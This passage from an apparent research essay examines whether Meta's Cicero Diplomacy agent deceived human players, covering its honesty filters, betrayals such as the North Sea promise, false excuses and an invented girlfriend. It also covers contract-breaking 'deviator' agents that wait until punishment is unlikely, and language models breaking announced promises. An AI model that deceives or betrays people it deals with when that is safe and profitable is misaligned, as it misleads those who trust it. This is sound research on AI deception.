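The researchers tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It rejected 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%), but also 24% of the other messages. That would leave seven contradictions among about 760 messages, reducing their share from 2% to just under 1%. With only 20 contradictions, the estimate is rough, and it may be too favourable because the researchers set the filter's threshold on the same messages.

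The filter checks only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, not the moves it asks other players to make. In one test game Cicero, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy replied that Cicero had suggested it.

### When an honest message is costly

An honest message can also reveal too much. Suppose Cicero, playing France, has an army in the Ruhr next to two empty German supply centres, Munich and Kiel. Germany has one army in Berlin that can cover either. Cicero plans to enter Munich. Success would add 0.04 to its expected score, on a scale where an equal share is 0.143. If Germany has to guess, the attack works half the time.

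| Message to Germany | What Germany covers | Expected gain for Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm moving to Munich." | Munich | 0 |
| "What do you think Russia will do?" | Munich or Kiel, at random | 0.02 |
| "I'm moving to Kiel." | Kiel | 0.04 |

Cicero's value filter makes this kind of comparison. It predicts how the listener would respond to each of eight candidate messages and calculates what Cicero's planned orders would then be worth. The filter acts only if the best and worst candidates differ in value by at least 0.007, or by a factor of at least 1.1, which happens about 15% of the time. It then removes the three worst messages, and Cicero picks one of the others at random.

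In this example, the lie about Kiel would get the highest value if Germany believed it. The value filter does not score messages higher for being true, so Cicero's honesty depends on the language model not writing the lie and on the contradiction filter catching it if it does.

Now suppose that all eight candidate messages are honest and each would help Germany block the attack. Cicero would do best to send nothing. But the filter that Bakhtin and colleagues document compares the candidates only with each other and removes at most three, so Cicero could still send one of the rest and lose its chance at Munich. Miller describes the filter as holding back any message that would leave Cicero worse off than silence, which doesn't match that documentation.

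In a test of the value filter, expert players looked at 127 situations and compared messages the filter had kept with messages it had removed. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. That is more than the 50% expected by chance, but it doesn't show that the filter raises Cicero's score.

Andrew Goff, an expert Diplomacy player on the team, doubts that revealing an attack does a player much harm. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he says that more truthful versions of Cicero were more likely to reveal their attacks but still performed better, though he gives no figures. A player who admits to an attack is easier to believe when promising peace, and the victim may suspect a bluff anyway. If Germany did not believe the message about Munich, it would still have to guess.

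### Deciding whether to write at all

Another model determines whether Cicero should write to a given player. It was trained on when people did and did not send messages, and its inputs include the board and the conversation but not Cicero's plan. If people tend to go quiet before attacking a neighbour, the model can copy that silence without any information that Cicero is about to attack.

The top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so the researchers added two rules to make Cicero write more. During the first two years of a game, Cicero tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to any player whom its first plan of the turn treats as a partner, for example in a joint attack. This second rule does not prompt Cicero to write to a player it plans to attack.

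Cicero also sends no message if its filters reject every candidate. In an online Q&A in December 2022, the developers, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero always generates messages from the moves it intends to make but may withhold details from a player it plans to attack.

### How firmly a message binds the final move

In games with five-minute turns, a separate computer handled the conversation with each player, and another updated Cicero's orders. Each message took 10 to 30 seconds to write. To finish in time, the computer writing to Italy, for example, did not restart its message when Germany sent one. Cicero could therefore send Italy a promise while Germany's message was changing the plan on which the promise was based.

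At the end of the turn, Cicero plays the set of orders *a* with the highest value of

*u*(*a*) + *λ* · log *τ*(*a*), with *λ* = 0.003.

Here *u*(*a*) is Cicero's expected final score if it plays *a* against the moves it predicts for the others. The anchor probability *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person in Cicero's place would play *a* after the same conversations. Cicero makes the same trade-off as piKL, except that it must choose one set of orders instead of a mixture.

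Suppose Cicero has promised to support Italy, and that after such a promise people give the support 80% of the time. An attack on Italy has an anchor probability of only 1%. Switching from support to attack then costs

0.003 × log(0.8/0.01) = 0.003 × 4.38 ≈ 0.013.

This is 1.3 percentage points of the total score, or about a tenth of an average player's share. If support gives Cicero an expected score of 0.200, Cicero keeps its promise when the attack would bring 0.210 but breaks it when the attack would bring 0.220. The penalty rises by only 0.002 each time the attack becomes half as likely under the anchor.

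A single supply centre can be worth far more than the penalty for breaking a promise. Suppose five players remain on the last turn, with 8, 8, 7, 6 and 5 centres, and Cicero has the 7. Its share of the score is 49/238, or 0.206. If it takes a centre from the player with 6, its share rises to 64/242, or 0.264. The gain of 0.058 is more than four times the penalty.

Cicero's messages therefore mostly match its plans when it sends them, but they only weakly constrain its later moves. It predicts many other players as if they were more constrained, using values of *λ* up to 0.3, a hundred times its own. At 0.3, the penalty for the same switch would be 1.3, more than the whole score of the game, so such a player would never break the promise. Goff said in the same question session that Cicero lied only by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. People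 disagree about whether this makes Cicero honest.

### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute turns, sending 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8% of the score, and the other six players in each game split the rest, an average of 12.4% each. Cicero's average was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The one player ahead of it in that group averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league. In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues still described it as the strongest AI agent trained to play Diplomacy at a human level.

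The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell the players until after the experiment that these games included an AI. In earlier tests without messages, some players had tried to identify the AI so they could attack it. During the league games, no message suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero, though one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards.

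Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of short turns kept Cicero's mistakes from giving it away as an AI. According to MetaAI_Official, the team first aimed for games with a day per turn, but these took too long to play enough of them. People write longer messages in such games and have more time to question a strange one.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate. In an average game, 2.6 support orders between Cicero and another player matched the supported player's move. The number would have been 2.1 if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before each turn's talks. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

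It is less clear that tying its messages to its plans helped Cicero win. In simulated games against six programs that imitated people, it averaged 32% of the score. Without intents or filters, it averaged 35.5%, partly because it sent more messages. A setting that made it send about four times as many messages raised its score to 50%. The imitators had learned to associate many friendly messages with friendly behaviour, and the content of the messages mattered little. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents made no measurable difference.

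People may react differently to careless messages, but the researchers did not have people play with a version of Cicero that lacked intents, because they expected it to frustrate the players. Wongkamjan and colleagues later found that Cicero still won after they removed some of its ability to communicate. The experiments therefore show that intents make Cicero's messages more accurate, but not that they help Cicero win more games.

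Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero's messages sometimes contradicted its plans or misdescribed the board. They also note that its intents describe only moves, so it had little control over when to ask a question, explain itself or reveal a secret.

Cicero did not consider how its messages would affect its relationships over the rest of the game. The model that estimates its future score uses the board and recent orders but not messages, so it gives an attack on Italy the same value whether or not Cicero has promised Italy support. A person might keep a promise that hurts their position this turn so that Italy will believe the next one, but Cicero could not include that benefit in its plans.

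## Whether Cicero deceived the people it played with

Cicero's developers and its critics disagreed about whether it was honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, went further, tweeting that Cicero never intentionally backstabs but sometimes changes its mind. In the team's online Q&A, MetaAI_Official likewise wrote that Cicero might drop a plan it had discussed but "does not intentionally lie".

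Park and colleagues read the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". They published this criticism first in August 2023 and then in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. In a summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Park, Goldstein and colleagues say the developers' claims of honesty are false. The developers had already made their main defence, that Cicero had changed its mind, in 2022, so the critics could answer it.

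A few misleading messages can't refute the claim that Cicero is "largely honest", because that claim is about how often it misleads people. One clear counterexample would be enough to refute "never intentionally", which is about how Cicero produces its messages.

### The examples from the transcripts

The best-known example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. It discussed with Germany a move into the North Sea against England, then promised England support if anyone moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and mentioned that England was counting on Cicero's support. It also agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

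In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Park and colleagues also cite the message about a girlfriend, which Cicero sent after its computer system failed for ten minutes.

The table compares these cases with the definitions of a lie, a broken commitment and a misleading silence.

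| What Cicero did | Lie? | Broken commitment? | Misleading silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised England support, then sent Germany to attack | Depends on its plan when it wrote | Yes, if it ordered no support | Yes |
| Agreed on a zone without troops, then proposed an attack | No clear sign of one | Yes, once it attacked | Yes |
| Attacked Russia despite an agreement | No clear sign of one | Yes | Yes, if it planned the attack before the turn ended |
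| Blamed its absence on a call with a girlfriend | False, but nothing suggests a plan to deceive | No | No |

The North Sea promise is the hardest case for the developers to defend, because Cicero made it after talking to Germany about the attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, since Cicero allied with England only after planning the betrayal.

The forum essay *we need to talk about cicero* points out that because Cicero replans with every message, it could have planned the attack with Germany, dropped the plan before writing to England, and taken it up again before its next message to Germany. Every message would then have matched its plan at the time. The essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because an intention has to last longer than a few seconds to count as one.

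Cicero may also have planned the attack throughout and written a promise that contradicted its plan. Its filter for such contradictions missed about a third of them in the developers' own test. Or the promise may have been too complicated for an intent, which lists planned moves and can't express support that depends on what another player does.

Cicero's stored plan when it wrote to England could help distinguish between these explanations, but Park and colleagues argue from the transcript. The transcript is strong evidence that Cicero misled England but much weaker evidence that it intended to.

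Park and colleagues define deception by its systematic effects, not by intent, so they don't need to prove that Cicero set out to deceive. They ask whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, and most people would call the North Sea promise deceptive. But a few selected examples can't establish how systematic the behaviour was, and Park and colleagues don't report how many promises Cicero kept.

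### How a sincere promise can lead to an attack

Cicero can betray an ally without ever writing a message that contradicts its current plan. Suppose it plays Italy and has an army next to Trieste, which belongs to its ally Austria. Supporting Austria would raise Cicero's expected share of the score by 0.010. Attacking Trieste would raise it by 0.050 if the city is empty and lower it by 0.020 if Austria guards it.

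Before talking to Austria, Cicero estimates a 70% chance that Austria will guard Trieste. Attacking Trieste is then worth 0.3 × 0.050 − 0.7 × 0.020 = 0.001 on average, so Cicero plans to support Austria and tells Austria it will. Austria thanks Cicero and announces that the army in Trieste will leave. Cicero now estimates only a 20% chance that Austria will guard Trieste, which raises the value of attacking to 0.8 × 0.050 − 0.2 × 0.020 = 0.036.

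If people rarely attack after such a promise, Cicero's penalty for departing from typical human play would lower the value of attacking by about 0.013, to 0.023. That is still more than twice the value of supporting Austria, so Cicero attacks. It planned to keep the promise when it made it, but the promise created the opportunity that made breaking it worthwhile.

The essay explains what Cicero lacks by comparing two people who each agree to share a flat with someone. The first has already secretly signed for another flat. The second agrees sincerely, then gets a dream job in a different town. This is only a change of plan, but the second person ought to tell the prospective flatmate right away. Cicero has no rule that makes it warn Austria when its plans change.

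*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) explains that Cicero's value filter selects messages that influence the partner's policy to Cicero's benefit. Once Cicero plans to attack Austria, a friendly question that keeps Austria relaxed will therefore tend to score better than a warning.

A similar betrayal can happen without any messages, where a rule requiring honest messages would not apply. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, once played Austria against Diplodocus, an agent that plays Diplomacy without messages. In the account that Dharna and colleagues published in August 2026, Zijlstra recalls that Diplodocus, as Italy, entered an Austrian home centre early on, then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units for no tactical reason. Zijlstra took this support as an offer to cooperate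 and left Austria slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

### Silences and excuses

Zijlstra also says that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to attack them or do something else that would clearly annoy them. The language model produced candidate messages that were honest about the plan, but a filter rejected all of them because sending them would have put Cicero at a disadvantage. Cicero also sometimes did not answer an ally who had turned down its favourite plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

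This account matches Miller's description of the value filter but not the documented version, which removes at most three of eight candidate messages. Other parts of Cicero, such as the model that controls when it sends messages, may have caused some of the silences.

Cicero often began the next turn by apologising for not having seen the other player's message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it had picked this up from human games, in which players often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. People often forgave the move as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which was by then in a much better position.

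Whether the silence was deceptive depends on what the other player had reason to expect. If an ally's proposal gets no answer, the ally knows there is no agreement and can prepare for the worst. But an ally who already has a promise of support will probably take silence to mean the promise stands.

The excuse is harder to defend. If Cicero had received the message and used it to plan its orders, both halves of the apology were false, and a person who wrote the same thing would be lying. Some messages may have come too late, and Zijlstra does not say how often the excuse was false.

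Cicero's honesty rule allows both silence and false excuses because it only compares messages with the moves Cicero currently plans to make. When Cicero stays silent, there is no message to compare, and an excuse about the past doesn't contradict any planned move. The language model can therefore copy a convenient falsehood from human players without any plan to deceive.

The girlfriend message got through the same gap, but the researchers were partly responsible for the players' belief that Cicero was human, since they had not told them it was an AI. Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to test whether Cicero could pass as human, and expected people to treat a known AI differently. They asked the players for consent before publishing any conversations.

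The same document acknowledges that conversational agents can learn to manipulate people, but notes that Cicero's intents cover only plans in a board game. This limits how the planner can direct the language model, but doesn't prevent the language model from inventing details about itself. Park and colleagues suggest that the invented girlfriend may have increased the other player's trust by making Cicero seem human.

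### Games with players who knew about the machine

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its word in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human and 99 Cicero seats. The players came from Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours. They knew a machine was present and guessed each turn which of the others were human.

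Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had been equally likely to win. In that case, it would win 20 or more only about 1% of the time, which is good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these players. In every country, it also finished with more supply centres on average than the humans did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and very small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

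Cicero no longer passed as human. The researchers scored the players' guesses with an F-score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 if every guess is right. The score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. Even people playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. They had advantages over the league players, including a warning, several copies of Cicero to compare and ten minutes per turn instead of five.

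The table gives the researchers' counts, with each percentage based on the messages sent to that kind of recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Lies the sender admitted | Messages the recipient thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | Not recorded | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | Not recorded |
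| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did. But it also sent about 205 messages per seat, against 107 for a human, and extra small talk lowers the rate without making anyone more reliable. The detector found almost the same number of broken commitments per seat in each game, about 1.3 by Cicero and 1.4 by a human.

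The detector is also often wrong, partly because it has to translate each message into moves. Experts reviewed 4,792 messages, including 39 that the detector had flagged. They agreed with 20 of the flags (a precision of 0.51) and found eight cases it had missed (a recall of 0.71). In one false alarm, Italy agreed to a retreat if it lost Serbia, and the detector translated this into a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes invents moves when a player just answers "Sure".

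About half of the program's warnings were wrong, and because people and Cicero write differently, it may make more errors on one group's messages than on the other's. The comparison would hold only if the errors were equally common for both. Cicero's lower rate, 0.76% against 1.2% for people, is therefore weak evidence that Cicero was more reliable.

The detector also misses many of the promises that worried Park and colleagues. It can't recognise a broken alliance, and it checks only the previous message for context. In one long conversation, it missed that Germany had agreed with France to keep their border free of troops while planning to enter the Ruhr. It would probably also miss the non-aggression agreement that Cicero broke with Russia. The detector could therefore find few broken promises about moves even if players often betrayed looser agreements.

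### Lies, changes of mind and suspicion

People in these games also changed their minds. Experts judged 1,611 messages that human players had sent in four of the games and marked 16 as deceptive, but the senders had labelled only three of those as lies. For example, England told Germany that it was holding London, labelled the message as true, and then moved the London army to Edinburgh. If players labelled their messages honestly, many of the promises they broke were changes of mind, which is also how Cicero's developers explained its betrayals.

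The senders had admitted to 75 lies in those messages, and the experts missed 72 of them. Many lies concern feelings or relationships, so an outsider can't easily check them against the moves. Counts of lies and counts of broken commitments therefore measure largely different things, and Cicero's low rate of broken commitments doesn't show that it rarely lied.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also recorded Cicero's plans, but used them to measure persuasion. They do not report how often Cicero sent a message that contradicted its plan at the time. That number would be the most direct test of the developers' claim.

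People lied to Cicero more often than to each other, but the published percentages exaggerate the difference. The paper reports that, of all 7,395 messages people sent, 3.7% were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other humans. But people wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to other humans, so they had more chances to lie to it. Lies made up 5.3% of the messages sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those sent to humans, so people lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often, not six times. The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold grudges, but they did not test this.

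Players also suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other, even though the detector found fewer broken commitments in its messages. They may have distrusted it because they knew a machine was playing. They may also have noticed things the detector can't identify, such as false excuses or friendly talk before an attack. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% said the same of the AI players.

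Suspicion was a poor guide to which messages were lies. Players doubted 162 messages from other humans, and only five of these were admitted lies. Those five were 11% of the 45 lies, and random suspicion at the same rate would have caught about three. Experts who reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received agreed with only 5 of 289 suspicions. The 14.4% figure therefore measures how much people distrusted Cicero rather than how often it lied.

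### Persuading people to change their moves

Cicero was also less persuasive than people. The researchers counted a suggestion as successful when the listener made the suggested move and had not planned it before the talks. Both humans and Cicero made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. Humans succeeded 21.1% of the time with other humans and 8.6% with Cicero. Cicero succeeded 10.9% of the time with humans and 7.0% with its own copies. The detector used for these counts was more accurate, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

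Part of the gap may be because Cicero requests only moves that the listener already seems fairly likely to make, and a suggestion can't count as a success if the listener had planned the move anyway. The players could also often tell which messages came from a machine, and the same messages might have persuaded them more if a person had sent them.

A lower success rate is not a fault if the aim is an honest partner, and the measure doesn't separate good advice from manipulation. But Wongkamjan and colleagues asked whether Cicero had mastered Diplomacy, which they take to include skilful deception. They conclude that it struggles with deception and persuasion and wins through strategy, while Park and colleagues call it an expert liar. Both can be partly right, because an agent can mislead people in some games without being especially good at it.

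Cicero's developers trained its language model to imitate human messages, not to find the ones that win games. Its victories therefore don't show that its mix of honesty and deception was close to the best one for winning, although the essay argues that they do.

### Does Cicero need language to win?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested how much talking helps by having seven copies of Cicero play each other in 180 games. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent their usual messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the rest.

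The researchers then estimated how many supply centres each kind of message was worth, controlling for which country each copy played. Messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more centres than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Neither kind of meaningful message was significantly better than random ones. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centres.

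The interval still includes a gain of almost one centre, which would matter in a game where an equal share is just under five. The comparison is also with random messages rather than silence, so it doesn't measure the full effect of being able to talk.

The result is even weaker evidence about games with people. Copies of Cicero plan in the same way, so they can probably predict each other fairly well without useful conversation. A person may stop cooperating after a random message, or become a loyal ally after a sincere explanation. To test this, the researchers proposed five to ten more games in which people would play against a version of Cicero that can discuss only moves.

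## Promises, contracts and punishment for breaking them

When Cicero's planner evaluated a move that would break a promise, it subtracted only a small penalty, which was based on a model of human habits rather than the betrayed player's possible response. A stronger remedy is to make agreements impossible to break, or at least to penalize players who break them. Kramár and colleagues tried both in Diplomacy, using agents that exchange formal offers instead of conversation.

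### Contracts as limits on the next move

A contract between two players can be defined as a restriction on the orders each may give next turn. If *A*ᵢ is the set of all orders that player *i* could give, a contract is a pair (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ), where *R*ᵢ is the part of *A*ᵢ that player *i* may still use and *R*ⱼ is the same for player *j*. Player *i* breaks the contract by giving orders outside *R*ᵢ, so a program can check every turn whether each player kept to it.

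The agents reach contracts through one of two protocols. Under mutual proposal, each pair of players has only one possible contract, a peace agreement. It forbids each player to move into provinces where the other has units, to enter or stay in the other's supply centres, or to help anyone else do so. The peace takes effect if both propose it. To decide whether to propose it, an agent simulates the coming turn many times with the peace and without it. A neural network estimates the agent's chance of winning from each resulting position, and the agent proposes peace if its average chance is higher with the peace than without it.

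Under propose-and-choose, a contract fixes every order that its two players will give. Each player can offer one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single contract from those it has offered or received. A contract takes effect only if both of its players choose it. A greedy offer is likely to fail because the other player can choose a contract with someone else.

Diplomacy allows at least 10²¹ combinations of orders per turn, so an agent can't compare every contract. It samples promising orders for both sides, pairs them up, and ranks the pairs by the Nash bargaining solution. Under this rule from game theory, the agent multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal and picks the contract with the largest product. For example, if Austria has a 14% chance of winning without a deal and Italy has 16%, the agent multiplies Austria's gain over 14% by Italy's gain over 16%.

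| Contract | Austria's chance | Italy's chance | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 17% | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| B | 18% | 20% | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 16% | 23% | 2 × 7 = 14 |

The rule picks B, although A and C would each add more in total. Both sides are more likely to agree when the gains are balanced.

Now suppose Italy could reach 19% through a deal with France. Italy would then refuse A. The product for B would fall to 4 × 1 = 4 and the product for C would become 2 × 4 = 8, so the rule would pick C. Italy gets a better deal because it has a better fallback. The agents estimate these fallbacks by repeatedly working out which deal each pair of players would make and updating everyone's alternatives.

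### Binding contracts help, and so does breaking them

Kramár and colleagues first tested binding contracts in games that mixed negotiating agents with silent ones, running 10,000 games for each mixture. Both kinds of agent chose their moves with the same neural networks, so any difference came from the contracts. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under propose-and-choose, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace agreements. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators.

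The researchers then let some agents break contracts. These deviators negotiated like the others, but before moving they assumed that their partners would keep the contract and compared the best orders it allowed with the best orders that broke it. They broke the contract if doing so was worth more. Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. A contract that lists every order is especially useful to a deviator, who can see exactly which cities the partner will leave open.

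Even a cruder deviator, which signed contracts and then chose its moves as if it had forgotten them, clearly beat the honest negotiators.

### Refusing to deal, or hitting back

One defence is to stop dealing with a player who has broken a contract. Agents that did this for the rest of the game removed much of the advantage that contract-breakers had, although contract-breakers could still have an advantage when few players used this defence.

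Sanctioning agents go further and try to make the deviator lose. Normally agent *i* chooses the orders that maximise *V*ᵢ, its own chance of winning. After player *j* breaks a contract with it, it maximises

*V*ᵢ − *αV*ⱼ,

where *α* sets how much it cares about lowering *j*'s chance of winning. Suppose Italy has betrayed Austria. If Austria ignores this and plays for itself, its chance of winning is 0.20 and Italy's is 0.30. If it punishes Italy, the chances are 0.17 and 0.15. Ignoring the betrayal scores 0.20 − 0.30*α* and punishing it scores 0.17 − 0.15*α*, so Austria punishes Italy if 0.15*α* is more than 0.03, which means *α* must be above 0.2.

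At *α* = 0.2, Austria would give up one point of its own chance of winning only if Italy lost at least five. Kramár and colleagues used *α* = 1, at which Austria would accept any loss if Italy lost more. With that value, ignoring the betrayal in the example scores −0.10 and punishing it scores 0.02.

When most of the players were sanctioning agents, which punish broken contracts, deviators who broke them won much less often than the sanctioning agents did. Against honest partners, the sanctioning agents did as well as ordinary negotiators, because they behaved the same way until someone broke a contract with them.

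These agents could always recognise a breach, which is much harder in ordinary conversation. The program that Wongkamjan and colleagues used to find broken commitments in Cicero's games raised about as many false alarms as correct ones. A sanctioning agent that relied on it would turn against many loyal allies and stay hostile until the end of the game.

### A deviator that waits

A deviator that breaks contracts for any small gain soon makes enemies. Kramár and colleagues therefore built one that learns when to start breaking them. It keeps all its contracts until a turn when the immediate gain from a breach is above one threshold and the threat of retaliation is below another. From then on, it breaks any contract it can gain from breaking.

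The agent measures the threat as the smaller of two numbers: its strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the combined chance of all the remaining players. If the deviator has a 60% chance, its partner 5% and the others 35%, the threat is 5% because the partner is too weak to do much. If the deviator has 50%, its partner 45% and the others 5%, the threat is also 5%, because the partner, though strong, is the deviator's only serious rival and would soon be fighting it anyway.

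The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds against six sanctioning agents. The table shows the results for the most successful pair under each protocol.

| | Peace agreements | Contracts fixing all orders |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach, in games with one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Games won after a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
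| Advantage over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The advantage is small. In a seven-player game, a 1.7% advantage means winning about 14.5% of the time when each sanctioner wins just under 14.3%.

The agent keeps 99.8% of its contracts out of prudence rather than trustworthiness. A trustworthy agent would keep a promise even when breaking it was safe and profitable, but this one waits for exactly that situation. A partner who judges it by the contracts it has kept will be most confident just before the betrayal. The partner still gets about 80 turns of reliable cooperation, but that cooperation lasts only as long as the threat of punishment does.

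That threat is fragile because punishing a betrayal lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. In the earlier example, Austria lowers its chance by 0.03 and can't undo the betrayal. If it learned only from its own wins, it might stop punishing or leave punishment to others. Deviators would then do better again, and the remaining sanctioners would have more of them to fight. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues describe their population of sanctioners as only near an equilibrium. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), which lets language models choose each round between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not, calls this incentive to avoid punishing a second-order dilemma.

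Language models don't necessarily punish the right players either. In an experiment in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models contributed to a shared pool, saw what the others had contributed, and could pay to punish them. Punishment did not increase cooperation. The models punished larger contributors more, and being punished in one round barely changed how likely a model was to punish others in the next. Kramár's agents punished the right players because the researchers had programmed them to.

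### How often language models break their promises

Language models make promises in ordinary sentences, so someone must judge what counts as a promise and whether the player kept it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets language models play Diplomacy without special training. The researchers had one copy of GPT-4o pick out the promises a model made as France and another compare them with France's next orders. By this measure, the four models tested broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2) of their promises. The table shows the rates for each kind of promise.

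| Model | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep promises that restrict them little and break those that would restrict them most. But the models may also have broken some promises because they were harder to carry out. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, while a promise of support requires an order that names the ally's exact move. The published instructions for writing orders listed each model's possible moves but left out support for other players' units, which the model had to work out from the map. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and the judge counted a failure to provide promised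 support as a breach.

The judge was also told to treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as promises. A suggestion that the other player turned down could therefore count as a broken promise.

Invalid orders alone probably can't explain rates this high. If each promise depended on one order, and these orders failed as often as others, errors would account for roughly 6 to 14 percentage points. Promising more joint attacks also doesn't fully explain why Kimi-K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini. If Kimi-K2 had made Gemini's mix of promises but broken each kind at its own rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

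The figures come from only eight games per model, and the instructions urged the models to expand aggressively. To check GPT-4o's judgments of the promises, the researchers ran it three times on 50 messages with different amounts of randomness. The runs agreed 84% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.5. This moderate agreement shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent with itself, but not that people would judge the promises the same way.

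The judge could also miss real betrayals, because it checked only the next set of orders. In autumn 1906 of one game, Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless Italy withdrew two armies, and offered to discuss a demilitarised zone if it did. Italy complied. In spring 1908 France invaded anyway, after noting in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was well placed to threaten Italy.

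The rates of 35% to 51% therefore measure how often models failed, for whatever reason, to do what they had said, not how often they set out to deceive. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a related failure outside games, in which an agent promises something it cannot do. An assistant without a timer might promise to send a reminder tomorrow. This still lets the user down, but punishment would not help.

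### Broken promises in simpler games

Ability matters less when a model only has to choose between a few actions. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six one-round games of this kind. They assigned each player a public announcement, told each model what everyone had announced, then asked what it would really do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, but they had not chosen to make those promises and had been told to maximise their payout.

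Some of these departures harmed nobody. In one game, going to a bar is worth 10 if fewer than half of the players go, and staying home is worth nothing. If everyone has announced they will stay home, one player can go anyway and gain 10 without harming the others. When a breach was profitable, the models committed it 72.9% of the time if it did not harm the group and 38.4% of the time if it did.

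A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had models make their own announcements. In each of ten rounds, every agent in a group of five wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in one game but did so 61.9% of the time in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the settings with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. Cicero's developers could attribute its betrayals to changes of mind, but that would not explain breaches planned before the announcement.

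Even so, the rate of broken announcements was a poor guide to cooperation. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents usually announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. The GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive dish and earned a third less. In groups that mixed different models, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. This gave some models an advantage from the first round that lasted through all ten.

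### Contracts that software enforces

If models can't rely on each other's word, they may do better with contracts that a program carries out. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six language models and four games where self-interest works against the group. One game is the dilemma between Austria and Italy with one point added to every payoff. Each model proposed a contract that set payments for particular actions, the players voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect if everyone accepted it.

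Suppose Austria and Italy agree that whoever attacks must pay 2 points to the other. If Italy supports Austria, Austria gets 1 by supporting Italy and 2 − 2 = 0 by attacking. If Italy attacks, Austria gets −1 + 2 = 1 by supporting and 0 by attacking, because the two payments cancel out. Supporting is now better in both cases, as it would be with any payment above 1.

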